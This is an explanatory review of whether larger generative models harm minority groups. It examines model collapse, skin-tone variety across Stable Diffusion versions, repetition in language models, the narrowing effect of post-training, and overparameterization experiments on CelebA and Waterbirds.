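# Do Larger Generative Models Lose Minority Groups? Scale, Model Collapse and Fairness

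## What does the argument claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a large collection of examples. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text piece by piece, and image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, turn a written description into a picture. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and developers usually measure a model's size by how many it has. Models have grown very fast. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists BERT, from 2019, with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, and Switch-C, from early 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes.

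Some researchers who study fairness in AI worry that making generative models larger comes at the expense of people who appear rarely in the training data. They argue that a model mostly learns what is common in its data, so making it larger, or adding more of the same web text, improves the common cases and does little for the rare ones, or even damages them. In their account, people then post the model's output online, and the next model trains on this synthetic data (training data that a model produced), which makes whatever was rare rarer still.

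That is really four claims:

- Claim 1: more parameters hurt minority groups.
- Claim 2: more training data hurts them.
- Claim 3: training on generated data removes them.
- Claim 4: scale makes that removal worse.

Each claim could be true while the others are false. For example, a researcher could accept Claim 3 and still think that a larger model would help a small language more than anything else could.

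### How an average can hide a loss

During training, the model assigns a probability to the right answer for each example, such as the next word in a sentence. The loss is high when that probability is low. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average loss across all the examples. Every example normally has equal weight, so a group that supplies 5% of the examples has 5% of the weight in that average.

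The consequence is easier to see with error rates than with losses. Suppose 95% of the examples come from a majority and 5% from a minority, and a model gets 4% of the majority's examples wrong and 20% of the minority's. Its average error is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 4.8%. A new version gets 2% of the majority's examples wrong and 30% of the minority's, for an average of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4%. Judged by average error, the usual measure, the new version is much better, but it makes 50% more errors on the minority's examples. With a 5% minority, the minority's error rate can rise by up to 19 points for every point the majority's falls without raising the average. With a 1% minority, it can rise by up to 99 points.

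Worst-group error, the highest error rate of any group, would have shown this, because it rose from 20% to 30%. But to measure it, someone has to choose the groups in advance and collect labelled examples from each.

Something similar has happened in practice. In the experiments for *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), language models went through repeated rounds of further training on generated text, using a dataset of biographies called Bias in Bios. Disparities between demographic groups grew even when perplexity improved. (Perplexity is a standard measure, calculated from the average loss, of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

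The arithmetic shows only that a model can have a good average error while harming the minority group. It gives no reason to expect that harm. A model that can reduce its error on both groups will lower the average by doing so, and the minority should do worse only if something forces a tradeoff between the groups or changes the data.

### Worse, or only further behind?

Developers forecast the benefits of growth with scaling laws. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines these as relationships between a model's performance and its size, the computation spent on training and the amount of training data, and adds that no universal law covers every case. A common simple form is

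E(F) = α · F^(−β)

where E is the error, F is the scale (parameters, data or computation), α sets the starting level and β sets how fast the error falls. If β is 0.1, a tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by about 21%.

E is typically an average over everybody, which is the complaint of *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023): a clean overall trend can obscure steadily poor performance for particular communities. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, offer a way around this. They fit the law separately for two kinds of test material and track the ratio of the errors:

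G(F) = γ · F^(Δβ)

Here γ is the initial disparity, and Δβ is the baseline group's β minus the other group's. A positive Δβ means the gap widens with scale. If β is 0.10 for the majority and 0.08 for the minority, each tenfold increase in scale cuts the majority's error by about 21% and the minority's by about 17%, so the minority's error falls but rises relative to the majority's.

This is close to what Held and colleagues found. They trained 255 language models and tested them on written English from different countries. Predictions improved with scale for every variety, but the gap with US English narrowed for Canada, stayed about level for Singapore, and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka by between 0.3% and 0.9% for each tenfold increase in computation.

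On a strict reading, scale did not hurt Nigerian English, because the error went down. Claims 1 and 2 as worded require the minority's error to go up. A widening gap is a real inequality and a reason to intervene, but it supports a weaker claim and calls for a different remedy. Shrinking the models would have narrowed that gap by making predictions worse for everyone, including Nigerians.

### Minority in the data, minority in society

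The Nigerian case also shows that a group can be a minority in the training data without being one in the population. Nigeria is the most populous country in Africa, but its English is a minority variety because relatively little of the training text comes from there. The tail of a distribution is its low-probability part. *Cracking the Code of Cascading Disparity Towards Marginalized Communities* (Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh, 2024) uses "long tail" for examples that seldom occur in training, even where the people concerned are no less common in the world than anyone else. Conversely, a small group that writes a great deal online may be well represented in the training data.

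Scarcity is only one of the difficulties they list. A marginalised group's data may also follow different patterns from the majority's, and may be more complicated internally because the group has its own dialects, customs and histories. More examples help most directly with scarcity, and may help less where a filter or labelling scheme has already misrepresented the group.

Farnadi and colleagues also attribute some of the harm to limited capacity, which makes a model prioritize patterns that work for the larger population. If that is the main mechanism, extra parameters should help the minority, contrary to Claim 1. So without experimental evidence, there are reasonable arguments both for and against the claim.

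### Four outcomes that often get merged

Imagine asking an image generator for a hundred portraits of doctors. Several quite different things could be wrong with the result.

The portraits might all look alike, which is a lack of variety. The generator might have poor accuracy on a particular group, such as drawing a Sikh turban as a hat. It might make stereotyped associations, drawing dark-skinned people when the prompt mentions poverty and light-skinned people when it mentions medicine. Finally, the group might make up too small a share of the data. This problem starts in the training set, but once people post the portraits online, the mix of faces in them also shapes the next model's training set.

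A newer model can improve on one measure of representation and get worse on another. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on portraits of people with stigmatised identities, such as a disability or a criminal record. The newest version, XL, produced darker skin tones on average than the oldest, which defaulted to light skin, but its tones varied less. A dataset built from XL's pictures would probably have a larger share of darker-skinned people and less variety in skin tone. Wilson and colleagues call the move away from light skin encouraging, but they also read it as a stronger association between stigma and dark skin.

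A finding that models have become less varied therefore cannot, by itself, show that they have become less accurate about anybody.

### Where the argument came from

The best-known early source is the section "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity" in a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. They dispute the assumption that a large enough sample of the web must represent humanity. They follow the data from its origin to the training set and find that each stage leaves some people out.

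Young people and people in developed countries are more likely to have internet access, and the sites that developers draw on have a still narrower range of users. OpenAI built the training data for its model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys have found that 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors are women or girls. Harassment and lopsided moderation drive some people off the large platforms and onto smaller sites, which crawlers are less likely to find because fewer pages link to them. Bender and colleagues give the example of older people who blog about age discrimination.

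Developers then filter the data. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the web pages that most resembled GPT-2's data, so the preferences of Reddit's users carried over into a much larger collection. Another large dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removes a good deal of pornography, but it also removes pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another, in which some of those words are ordinary vocabulary.

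This is a strong case about who is in the data, and it concerns share and association much more than the other two outcomes. It supports the argument about scale less than people sometimes suppose. Bender and colleagues measure a model's size by both parameters and data, and they ask in their subtitle whether language models can be too big, but nothing in the chain from web access to filtering depends on the number of parameters. The case is also that more data will not fix the problem, which is different from showing that more data does harm. Suppose a training set grows from one million pages to ten million while a group's share falls from 5% to 4%. The group's pages then increase from 50,000 to 400,000. Claim 2 depends largely on whether a model learns from the share or from the count.

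The part of the argument about generated data came later. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) developed an idea they had first posted in 2023. They called the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output "model collapse". At first, a model loses the tails of the original distribution. Eventually its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They connect this to minorities in one sentence of their discussion, noting that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups. That is plausible, but their language experiment measured perplexity on a general text dataset and did not track any social group. *Fairness Feedback Loops: Training on Synthetic Data Amplifies Bias* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) addressed fairness directly.

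Neither work is about making models bigger. Shumailov and colleagues ran the language experiment on a single model of 125 million parameters, so they could not compare sizes. They do discuss a model's expressive power, roughly its ability to fit complicated patterns, and say it may either counteract the noise from sampling or compound it.

In the Stable Diffusion study, Wilson and colleagues found less varied skin tones in XL, the largest of their three models. They suggest that visual bias may worsen when developers improve models mainly by adding parameters or training data, because the model then "loses its ability to generalize from minority data points". They cite the two collapse papers for this, but the citation doesn't support a claim about size. Shumailov and colleagues kept the size of the model fixed and changed where its data came from, whereas testing the effect of size would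 require changing the size and keeping the data source fixed. The comparison of the three versions also doesn't establish that XL trained on pictures from earlier models, and XL differed in more than size, with an extra text encoder and new ways of preparing its training images. Wilson and colleagues present the idea as a possibility and ask for further research, so later writers misrepresent it when they repeat it as a finding.

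Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, give the fullest recent version of the worry and explicitly try to connect Bender and colleagues' argument to the work on collapse. They argue that collapse removes the tails of the data first. Because the languages and viewpoints of communities with few resources are already in the tails, those communities will suffer first and most. This is mainly an argument for Claim 3. They concede that they use "model collapse" in more than one sense, with different consequences. In one sense, rare cases disappear, while in the other, data becomes less useful. They illustrate the second sense with a theoretical model in which cutting the loss to a tenth takes ten times as much data when all of it is real, and a hundred times as much when 10% is synthetic. That kind of collapse would burden everyone, and how unequally it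 did so would depend on who could afford to collect more data. They also allow that models may stabilise if enough real data stays in the mix, and that collapse may be partly a symptom of unequal resources.

### What would test each claim

To test Claim 1, researchers would train models of several sizes on the same data in the same way, and measure the error for the minority group at each size. Error that rises with the number of parameters would support the claim. If error falls or stays the same across a wide range of sizes and groups, the claim is wrong, at least for accuracy. Comparing successive commercial releases can't isolate the effect of size, because developers change many things at once.

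Held and colleagues ran a test of roughly this kind. When they enlarged the model but kept the amount of data fixed, the gaps between varieties of English changed much as they had in the main experiment. Adding data without enlarging the model improved performance on all the varieties together and barely changed the gaps. This suggests that the extra parameters widened the gaps, though the models were small by commercial standards, and a wider gap does not necessarily mean that error rose for any variety.

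Testing Claim 2 requires keeping the model fixed while the amount of training data grows. Ideally, the test would have two versions, one in which the minority keeps its share of the data and one in which the new data comes almost entirely from the majority. If the minority's error rises in both, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If it rises only in the second, the cause is the mixture of groups, which developers could change without giving up the added data.

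To test Claim 3, researchers would train a chain of models, each on the output of the last, and a control chain that gets the same amount of fresh real data at every step. The minority has to lose more in the first chain than in the control. Within the first chain, it also has to lose more than the majority, or else the finding is general decay. Whether the chain keeps the original examples matters too, since discarding them at each step makes the test much harsher.

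Claim 4 is the hardest to establish because it concerns the interaction between model size and type of training data. Testing it requires small and large models, each trained once on real data and once on generated data. Suppose the switch to generated data raises the minority's error rate from 20% to 26% in the small model and from 12% to 20% in the large one. The increase is six points in the small model and eight in the large one, so Claim 4 holds in this example, even though the large model still makes fewer errors on the minority.

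## Have generative models become less varied as they grew?

Image generators have mostly become less varied as they grew. Several audits have found that newer, larger models produce more similar images when a prompt leaves details open. Language models also give repetitive answers, but there is much less evidence about whether size makes this worse. Developers changed other things as they made both kinds of model bigger, and some of those changes can reduce variety even when model size stays the same.

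### Skin tones in three versions of Stable Diffusion

The most detailed evidence about people comes from the Stable Diffusion study by Wilson and colleagues. They used a published list of 93 stigmatised identities, including having psoriasis, being Muslim, being homeless and having less than a high school education. They put each identity into the same prompt, for a front-facing colour photo of a person against a neutral background in daylight, and generated 50 images per prompt with each version. Another prompt asked for a person without mentioning a stigma. The network that produces the image has about 860 million parameters in version 1.5, 865 million in version 2.1 and 2.6 billion in XL.

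A program located the skin in each image and reduced it to one representative colour. Wilson and colleagues describe that colour mainly by its lightness, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and its hue angle, which gives its position between red and yellow. They count skin above 55 degrees as yellowish and the rest as reddish. To compare two skin tones they use ΔE, an estimate of how different two colours look to a person. In its simplest form, ΔE is a distance:

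ΔE = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

Here L is lightness, a is the colour's position between green and red, and b is its position between blue and yellow. The version in the study adds corrections because the eye notices some differences more easily than others. Identical colours have a ΔE of 0, and the ΔE between black and white is 100.

A color difference (ΔE) below 5 is hard to see on a face. This threshold comes from research on matching skin for face transplants, where tones that close looked very similar or indistinguishable. Wilson and colleagues measured how far each portrait was from the average tone for its prompt, so a low mean indicates that the 50 portraits have similar skin tones. Two portraits can still look different when both are within 5 of the average, because if each is 4 away in opposite directions, they are about 8 apart.

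Mean ΔE in the images that Wilson and colleagues generated:

| Prompts | v1.5 | v2.1 | XL | Fall from v1.5 to XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stigmatised identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 | 44% |
| No stigma (one prompt) | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 | 40% |
| Ethnicity | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 | 30% |
| Disease | 7.94 | 8.03 | 3.93 | 51% |
| Physical traits | 8.19 | 7.72 | 4.04 | 51% |
| Drug use | 8.13 | 10.52 | 6.38 | 22% |

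Variety fell both for stigmatised identities and for the no-stigma prompt. The fall was four percentage points larger for stigmatised identities, but the no-stigma figure comes from a single prompt with 50 images, so the gap is weak evidence that stigmatised people lost more variety.

The ethnicity prompts didn't lose the most variety either. Wilson and colleagues state in their abstract that Stable Diffusion homogenises racial and ethnic identities more than others. That roughly fits v1.5, where only the education prompt had a lower ΔE. It doesn't fit XL, where seven of the other eleven stigma categories, and the no-stigma prompt, had less variety than ethnicity did. The disease result is arguably more troubling, since narrowing the range of skin tones makes some sense when a prompt names an ethnicity but none when it names diabetes.

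The abstract mistakenly states that XL depicts 60.29% of stigmatised identities as less diverse than non-stigmatised ones. In the body of the paper, that figure is for v2.1, and the figure for XL is 64.82%. The figure for v1.5 is 60.48%, so the increase from v1.5 to XL is only about four points.

The figure is also less telling than it looks. It is the percentage of stigmatised-identity images whose ΔE is below the no-stigma average. In v1.5 about 60% of images were below that average even though stigmatised identities had the higher mean, presumably because a minority of unusual portraits pulled the mean up. The share of images with a ΔE below 5 changed far more, from 31.49% in v1.5 and 29.91% in v2.1 to 66.89% in XL. (Wilson and colleagues print the increases as 37.40% and 38.98%, but their percentages give 35.40 and 36.98 points.)

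In three collections of photographs of real faces, the standard deviation of skin lightness ranges from 10.1 to 12.0. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 fell within that range, at 10.9 and 11.1, but XL dropped to 8.2. The photograph collections contain too few dark skin tones, so skin lightness probably varies even more among real people.

XL's portraits had a narrower spread of skin lightness than v1.5's, but they were also darker on average, with a mean lightness of 57.5 against 66.5. If lightness follows a bell curve in each version, the means and standard deviations imply that very light tones (75 or above) fell from about 22% of portraits in v1.5 to 8% in v2.1 and 2% in XL. Very dark tones (40 or below) rose from about 1% to 4%, then fell to 2%. These rough estimates suggest that the portraits mostly lost light skin tones between v1.5 and XL, and that very dark tones became rarer only from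 v2.1 to XL.

Some of the darkening looks like stereotyping. For the prompt about Black or African American people, mean lightness fell from 45.9 in v2.1 to 32.7 in XL, while across all prompts it fell by about two points. A model can add dark-skinned portraits in this way while showing less accurately how much skin tone varies among Black people.

### What else changed between the versions

Versions 1.5 and 2.1 are almost exactly the same size. Between them, the developers replaced the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, and used a different filter for explicit images, but skin tone variety barely changed. XL has three times as many parameters as version 2.1, and its skin tone variety was much lower.

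That pattern is what one would expect if size reduced variety. Unfortunately, besides its extra text encoder, XL differs from v2.1 in three other ways:

- It has a retrained autoencoder, the component that converts between pixels and the compressed form in which the model works.
- During training it received each picture's resolution and cropping position as extra information.
- It produces images of 1024 by 1024 pixels by default, where the older versions produce 512 by 512.

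Any of these could affect how often the model falls back on a typical face. For example, the extra information about cropping was meant to prevent badly framed pictures. A model that frames every portrait alike may also light every portrait alike, which would make skin tones look more similar. This is speculation, but we can't rule it out because the three releases provide only one comparison between small and large.

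The same releases also show that a model's output can change a lot without the model growing. About three quarters of the darkening between v1.5 and XL had already happened by v2.1, which has about as many parameters as v1.5.

Another audit, *Stable Bias* (Luccioni et al., 2023), compared Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2 with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2 showed the least diversity, followed by v2 and then v1.4. Versions 1.4 and 2 are equal in size, with the same parameter counts as 1.5 and 2.1, so size can't explain why v2 was less diverse than v1.4. The audit also found that all three systems under-represented marginalised identities, though to different extents.

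This seems to conflict with the table above, in which variety held steady between v1.5 and v2.1. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. Wilson and colleagues measured only skin colour, and a set of portraits can keep its range of skin tones while the proportion of men rises. They also cite an earlier audit in which XL amplified bias compared with previous releases, but several things changed at once in that comparison too.

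### Wider comparisons of image models

More models help, because they make it possible to look for cases where size and variety come apart. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, measured the variety of 12 image generators from three families. They wrote prompts about 100 common things without specifying details, such as a cookie in a bakery, and produced 60,000 images with each model. A second AI model then answered questions about the images, such as what shape the cookie was. The score is the normalised entropy of the answers:

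score = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

where pᵢ is the share of images with answer i and k is the number of possible answers. It is 1 when all the answers are equally common and 0 when every image has the same one. With two possible answers, a split of 84 to 16 scores about 0.63 and a split of 90 to 10 scores about 0.47.

Those are close to the best and worst results. The earliest versions of Stable Diffusion scored 0.64, XL scored 0.59, and FLUX.1-dev, the newest and largest kind of model in the test, scored 0.47. When Rassin and colleagues asked FLUX.1-dev for a princess at a children's party, it consistently drew a white princess in a dress and tiara. However, the score doesn't show which groups are missing, so a model that drew only Black princesses would score the same for ethnicity as one that drew only white ones.

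Across the 12 models, the correlation between size and variety was −0.7. Rassin and colleagues call this a possible inverse-scaling law, meaning that results get worse as models grow. They don't claim that size is the cause, because the sample is small and the models differ in data and architecture.

Comparing the medium, large and extra-large versions of DeepFloyd comes closest to a proper test of size. Their variety scores were 0.64, 0.62 and 0.61. Variety fell as size rose, but only by 0.03 in total, and the standard error on each score is up to 0.02.

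Other pairs in the same test show bigger differences that size cannot explain. The 2-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3 is smaller than XL but scored 0.47, against 0.59 for XL. XL-Turbo, a version of XL trained further to produce pictures in fewer steps, scored 0.52. The extra training coincided with a loss of 0.07, more than twice the loss across the whole DeepFloyd family.

Rassin and colleagues offer two explanations that don't depend on size. One is that variety declines as models get better at following prompts. Models that more often left out the requested object, or otherwise produced an image that fitted none of the listed answers, had more varied output (correlation 0.8). The scoring excludes those images, so they don't inflate the result directly, but chance may determine more of the picture when a model follows the prompt less closely.

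The other explanation is that captions leave out typical details. People rarely write "yellow banana" under a picture of a yellow banana, so a model learns that an unqualified "banana" is yellow. For the same unspecific captions, the training images of three early Stable Diffusion versions scored 0.64 or 0.65 for variety, and the models' own images scored between 0.62 and 0.68. Those versions therefore reproduced about as much variety as their training images contained. Rassin and colleagues did not run this check on XL or FLUX, so it is unclear whether the larger models had less varied training images or lost variety that was there.

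Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, measured separately what a model draws by default and what it can draw on request. They asked four models for everyday objects, first without details ("a table in a living room") and then with them ("a glass table in a living room"). To score default variety, they subtracted the average imbalance among possible attributes from 1, so a higher score means more variety. Their score for drawing on request measures how strongly the requested attribute stands out from the alternatives.

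| Parameters | Default variety | Drawing on request |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Default variety fell as model size rose, though unevenly. It fell by only 0.003 from 1.9 to 8.1 billion parameters, a more than fourfold increase in size. The two larger models were better than the smaller ones at drawing what the prompt specified. For example, both could draw a convertible car when asked, while the 1.9-billion model had trouble doing so. There were exceptions, such as a boat on land, which the 12-billion model was worse at drawing than the others were.

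Those two scores could have different consequences for a minority group. A large model may produce a better picture than a small one when asked for a Sikh doctor, but may be less likely to show a Sikh doctor when asked only for a doctor. Teotia and colleagues excluded people from their prompts, though, so applying their result to social groups is an extrapolation.

They also changed only the guidance setting, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, in the 1.9-billion-parameter model. Raising it from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered default variety from 0.839 to 0.802 and improved drawing on request from 0.261 to 0.315. The loss of 0.037 in default variety is larger than the difference between the smallest and largest models. Teotia and colleagues held guidance at 7.5 for the main comparison, so it doesn't explain the trend in the table. But the trend is small compared with the effect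 of a setting that developers and users routinely choose.

Training images mattered a great deal too. Teotia and colleagues knew the training data for a version of the same model, and in that version the scores for individual attributes in the training images and the generated images had a correlation of 0.85. In one worrying mismatch, flying birds were fairly common in the training images, yet the model rarely generated one unless prompted.

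In *RAIGen*, Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for attributes that a model can draw but seldom does. They searched the internal activity of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and XL for features that rarely switch on, described each one in words, and counted how often it appeared in the model's images. For prompts about occupations, these rare attributes appeared in 20.5% of images from v1.4 and 19.4% from XL. For everyday scenes, the figures were 22.0% and 19.9%. Female doctors were among the rare attributes in XL.

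Sreelatha and colleagues reasonably conclude that a model with more capacity does not necessarily express rare features more often. The figures are weaker evidence that XL got worse, because the differences are slight and the search, which ran separately on each model, could find different attributes in each. Both models could also still produce the rare attributes. When Sreelatha and colleagues rewrote the occupation prompts to mention those attributes, the imbalance fell by more than half in both models.

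Most people do not use image generators exactly as the developer released them. Hugging Face, a public repository, hosts about 56,000 text-to-image models, many of them fine-tuned versions of a few originals. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compares foundation models with versions adapted for photorealism, animation or art, and reports a trade-off between artistic style transfer and perceived bias. Adapting a model to a style can change which people it depicts without changing its size.

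### Repetition in language models

Measuring variety in text is harder, because two answers can share an idea without sharing any words. The usual method converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and a similarity near 0 means the texts have little in common.

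In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) applied this to more than 70 language models. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Different models' answers also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Alibaba models gave the same answer: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

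As a baseline for the 0.8 figure, Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is easy to exceed, since any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and a format. They looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8.

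This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Jiang and colleagues found 61.2% of pairs above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, two to three times the rate for different ideas. They have since revised their paper, which now describes the comparison with unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

A more serious gap is that neither team has a human baseline. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and many people might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without a human comparison, the studies can show that models repeat themselves a lot, but not that they do so more than people.

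Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors and found the river in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original models and in 80.5% of answers from 15 more recent ones made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a hint that the newer models were, if anything, less repetitive. But the wording of the request differed slightly, and much of the added variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors. Among the newer models' answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%.

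None of this concerns minority groups directly. Wilson and colleagues cite a more relevant result from Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in which language models described stigmatised groups more uniformly than other groups. If that is typical, low variety harms some groups more than others, because models more often reduce their members to a single type.

### How post-training can narrow the answers

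The main training of a language model produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document. Developers then post-train it to make it a useful assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This further training also penalizes the language model for moving too far from the base model.

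The ideal outcome of that procedure has a simple formula:

p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here p_base(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had in the base model. So in principle, preference training can remove bad answers and keep the full variety of good ones.

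This breaks down if raters lean even slightly towards what feels familiar. Suppose that, among good answers, the reward includes a bonus for typicality, equal to α times the logarithm of the base model's probability. Putting that into the formula gives

p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + α/β)

The exponent is greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. If the nurse is a woman in 90% of a base model's stories about nurses and a man in 10%, and α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the ratio of women to men rises from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. Male nurses fall from one story in ten to about one in 80, even if no rater objects to them. A weaker penalty strengthens the effect, because α/β grows as β shrinks.

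In an experiment from *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. By default, it usually made the nurse a woman in a heterosexual relationship. When the opening words referred to the nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes continued the sentence awkwardly so that the nurse was still female. The experiment did not include the base model, so the default could have come from the original training text, post-training or both.

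Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the cleanest way to separate the two explanations. Both have the same number of parameters, so any difference in variety must come from something other than size. Rios-Sialer summarises several such comparisons, in which post-trained models had less conceptual diversity than their base versions, concentrated their probability on a narrower set of continuations and used less varied language. Rios-Sialer also cites evidence that the composition of the post-training data causes this loss and that adjusting how the model samples its answers does not reverse it.

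That last point is in some tension with the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues. They increased measured variety just by rewording the request, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Averaged over 12 topics, the number of independent directions in which one model's answers varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. So prompting can evidently shift a model away from its most common answer, but it hasn't been shown to recover a wide range of ideas.

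For language models, post-training is therefore a better-supported cause of narrow output than size, but the evidence doesn't include a good test of size. The 25 models that Jiang and colleagues report in most detail are the strongest or largest from their families, and such a test would also need the smaller ones. Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear why models resemble each other, and mention shared data and contamination with synthetic data as possible causes. Size might also matter indirectly, if larger models learn the raters' preferences more thoroughly.

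The evidence that size reduces variety is stronger for image generators, but still modest. The DeepFloyd results suggest a small loss of variety as models in one family grew, and the broader trend is in the same direction. But XL-Turbo lost more variety through further training than the DeepFloyd models did through growth. Selecting for user preferences may also reduce variety here. Teotia and colleagues attribute the limited diversity of leading image models to developers optimising for human preference alone. In a user study, people chose XL's images 36.93% of the time and v2.1's 6.71%. Developers who keep whatever users like best could end up with models of any size that produce polished, typical pictures.

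Researchers could separate the two causes by sampling several sizes of one model, all trained on the same data, before and after identical post-training. If the larger base models were less varied, size would explain at least part of the loss. If variety fell with size only in the post-trained versions, the remedy would be to change how developers collect and use preferences. Making the models smaller without that change would sacrifice capability for only a little more variety.

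## Do extra parameters make a model worse on minority groups?

Extra parameters make a model worse on minority groups under some training methods. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) enlarged image classifiers until they fitted every training example. On one dataset, the error rate for the worst-served group more than doubled while the average error fell. Later experiments with ordinary training mostly found no such harm, and in some of them larger models did better on the minority group. These results are compatible because the small models in the first experiment had a protection that the small models in the later ones lacked.

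Nearly all this work uses classifiers, which choose a label for an input, so it measures accuracy on a group but not variety.

### How a model can fit a minority and still fail it

One task is to label photographs of celebrities in the CelebA dataset as blond or not blond. The blond people are mostly women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. Gender is therefore a spurious feature, a cue that goes with the right answer in most training examples but does not determine it.

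The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a model can fit every training example exactly, and a model larger than that is overparameterised. Many different settings of its parameters give zero training error, so training error alone doesn't determine which one it learns. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training then favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. Memorising an example here means fitting it through details that belong to it alone and don't help with any other.

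Suppose there are ten training photographs. Nine show blond women or dark-haired men, and the tenth shows a blond man. The model has a gender cue and a hair cue, each worth +1 when it points to "blond" and −1 when it points to "not blond". The gender cue is right for everyone except the blond man. The hair cue is right for him but, because of bad lighting, wrong for three of the other nine. A large model can also pick up one private detail in each photograph, such as a mark on the wall. Its score for photograph i is

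score = c · hair + s · gender + qᵢ

where c and s are the weights on the two cues and qᵢ is an adjustment based on the private detail. Training requires a score of at least +1 for blond people and at most −1 for the rest.

If the model uses only gender (s = 1), it classifies nine photographs correctly, but the blond man scores −1 and needs an adjustment of 2. If it uses only hair (c = 1), three photographs need an adjustment of that size. For simple linear classifiers like this one, training moves towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 1² + 2² = 5 for the gender rule and 1² + 3 × 2² = 13 for the hair rule. The smallest sum, about 3.6, comes from combining the cues, with c ≈ 0.24 and s ≈ 0.68.

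The model labels every training photograph correctly, including the only one of a blond man. But the details unique to each training photograph don't apply to a new blond man, so even if the hair cue is right, his score is 0.24 − 0.68 = −0.44 and the model labels him "not blond".

A small model cannot memorise the details of individual photographs and has to get some of them wrong. Ordinary training counts every photograph equally, so the small model also uses gender, which fails on one photograph in ten, rather than hair, which fails on three in ten. Reweighting gives each group the same total weight. The gender rule then has a weighted error of 50%, because it fails on the whole minority, while the hair rule's is about 17%. A small reweighted model therefore uses hair, and will correctly identify many of the blond men in new photographs.

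### The experiments on hair colour and birds

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet10, and increased its width from 1 to 96. Their other dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through an existing network, which they left unchanged, and trained a classifier on random combinations of its outputs. They varied the model's size by using between 1 and 10,000 combinations.

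The table gives the test error for the worst group:

| Training method and size | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted, overparameterised | over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Ordinary, every size | over 50% | about 44% |

On CelebA, the best small model was the narrowest network, and on Waterbirds it was the one with 90 random combinations. Their training error on the worst group was 12.4% and 17.7% respectively, while the overparameterised models had none. The large models did worst on the smallest groups, which were blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

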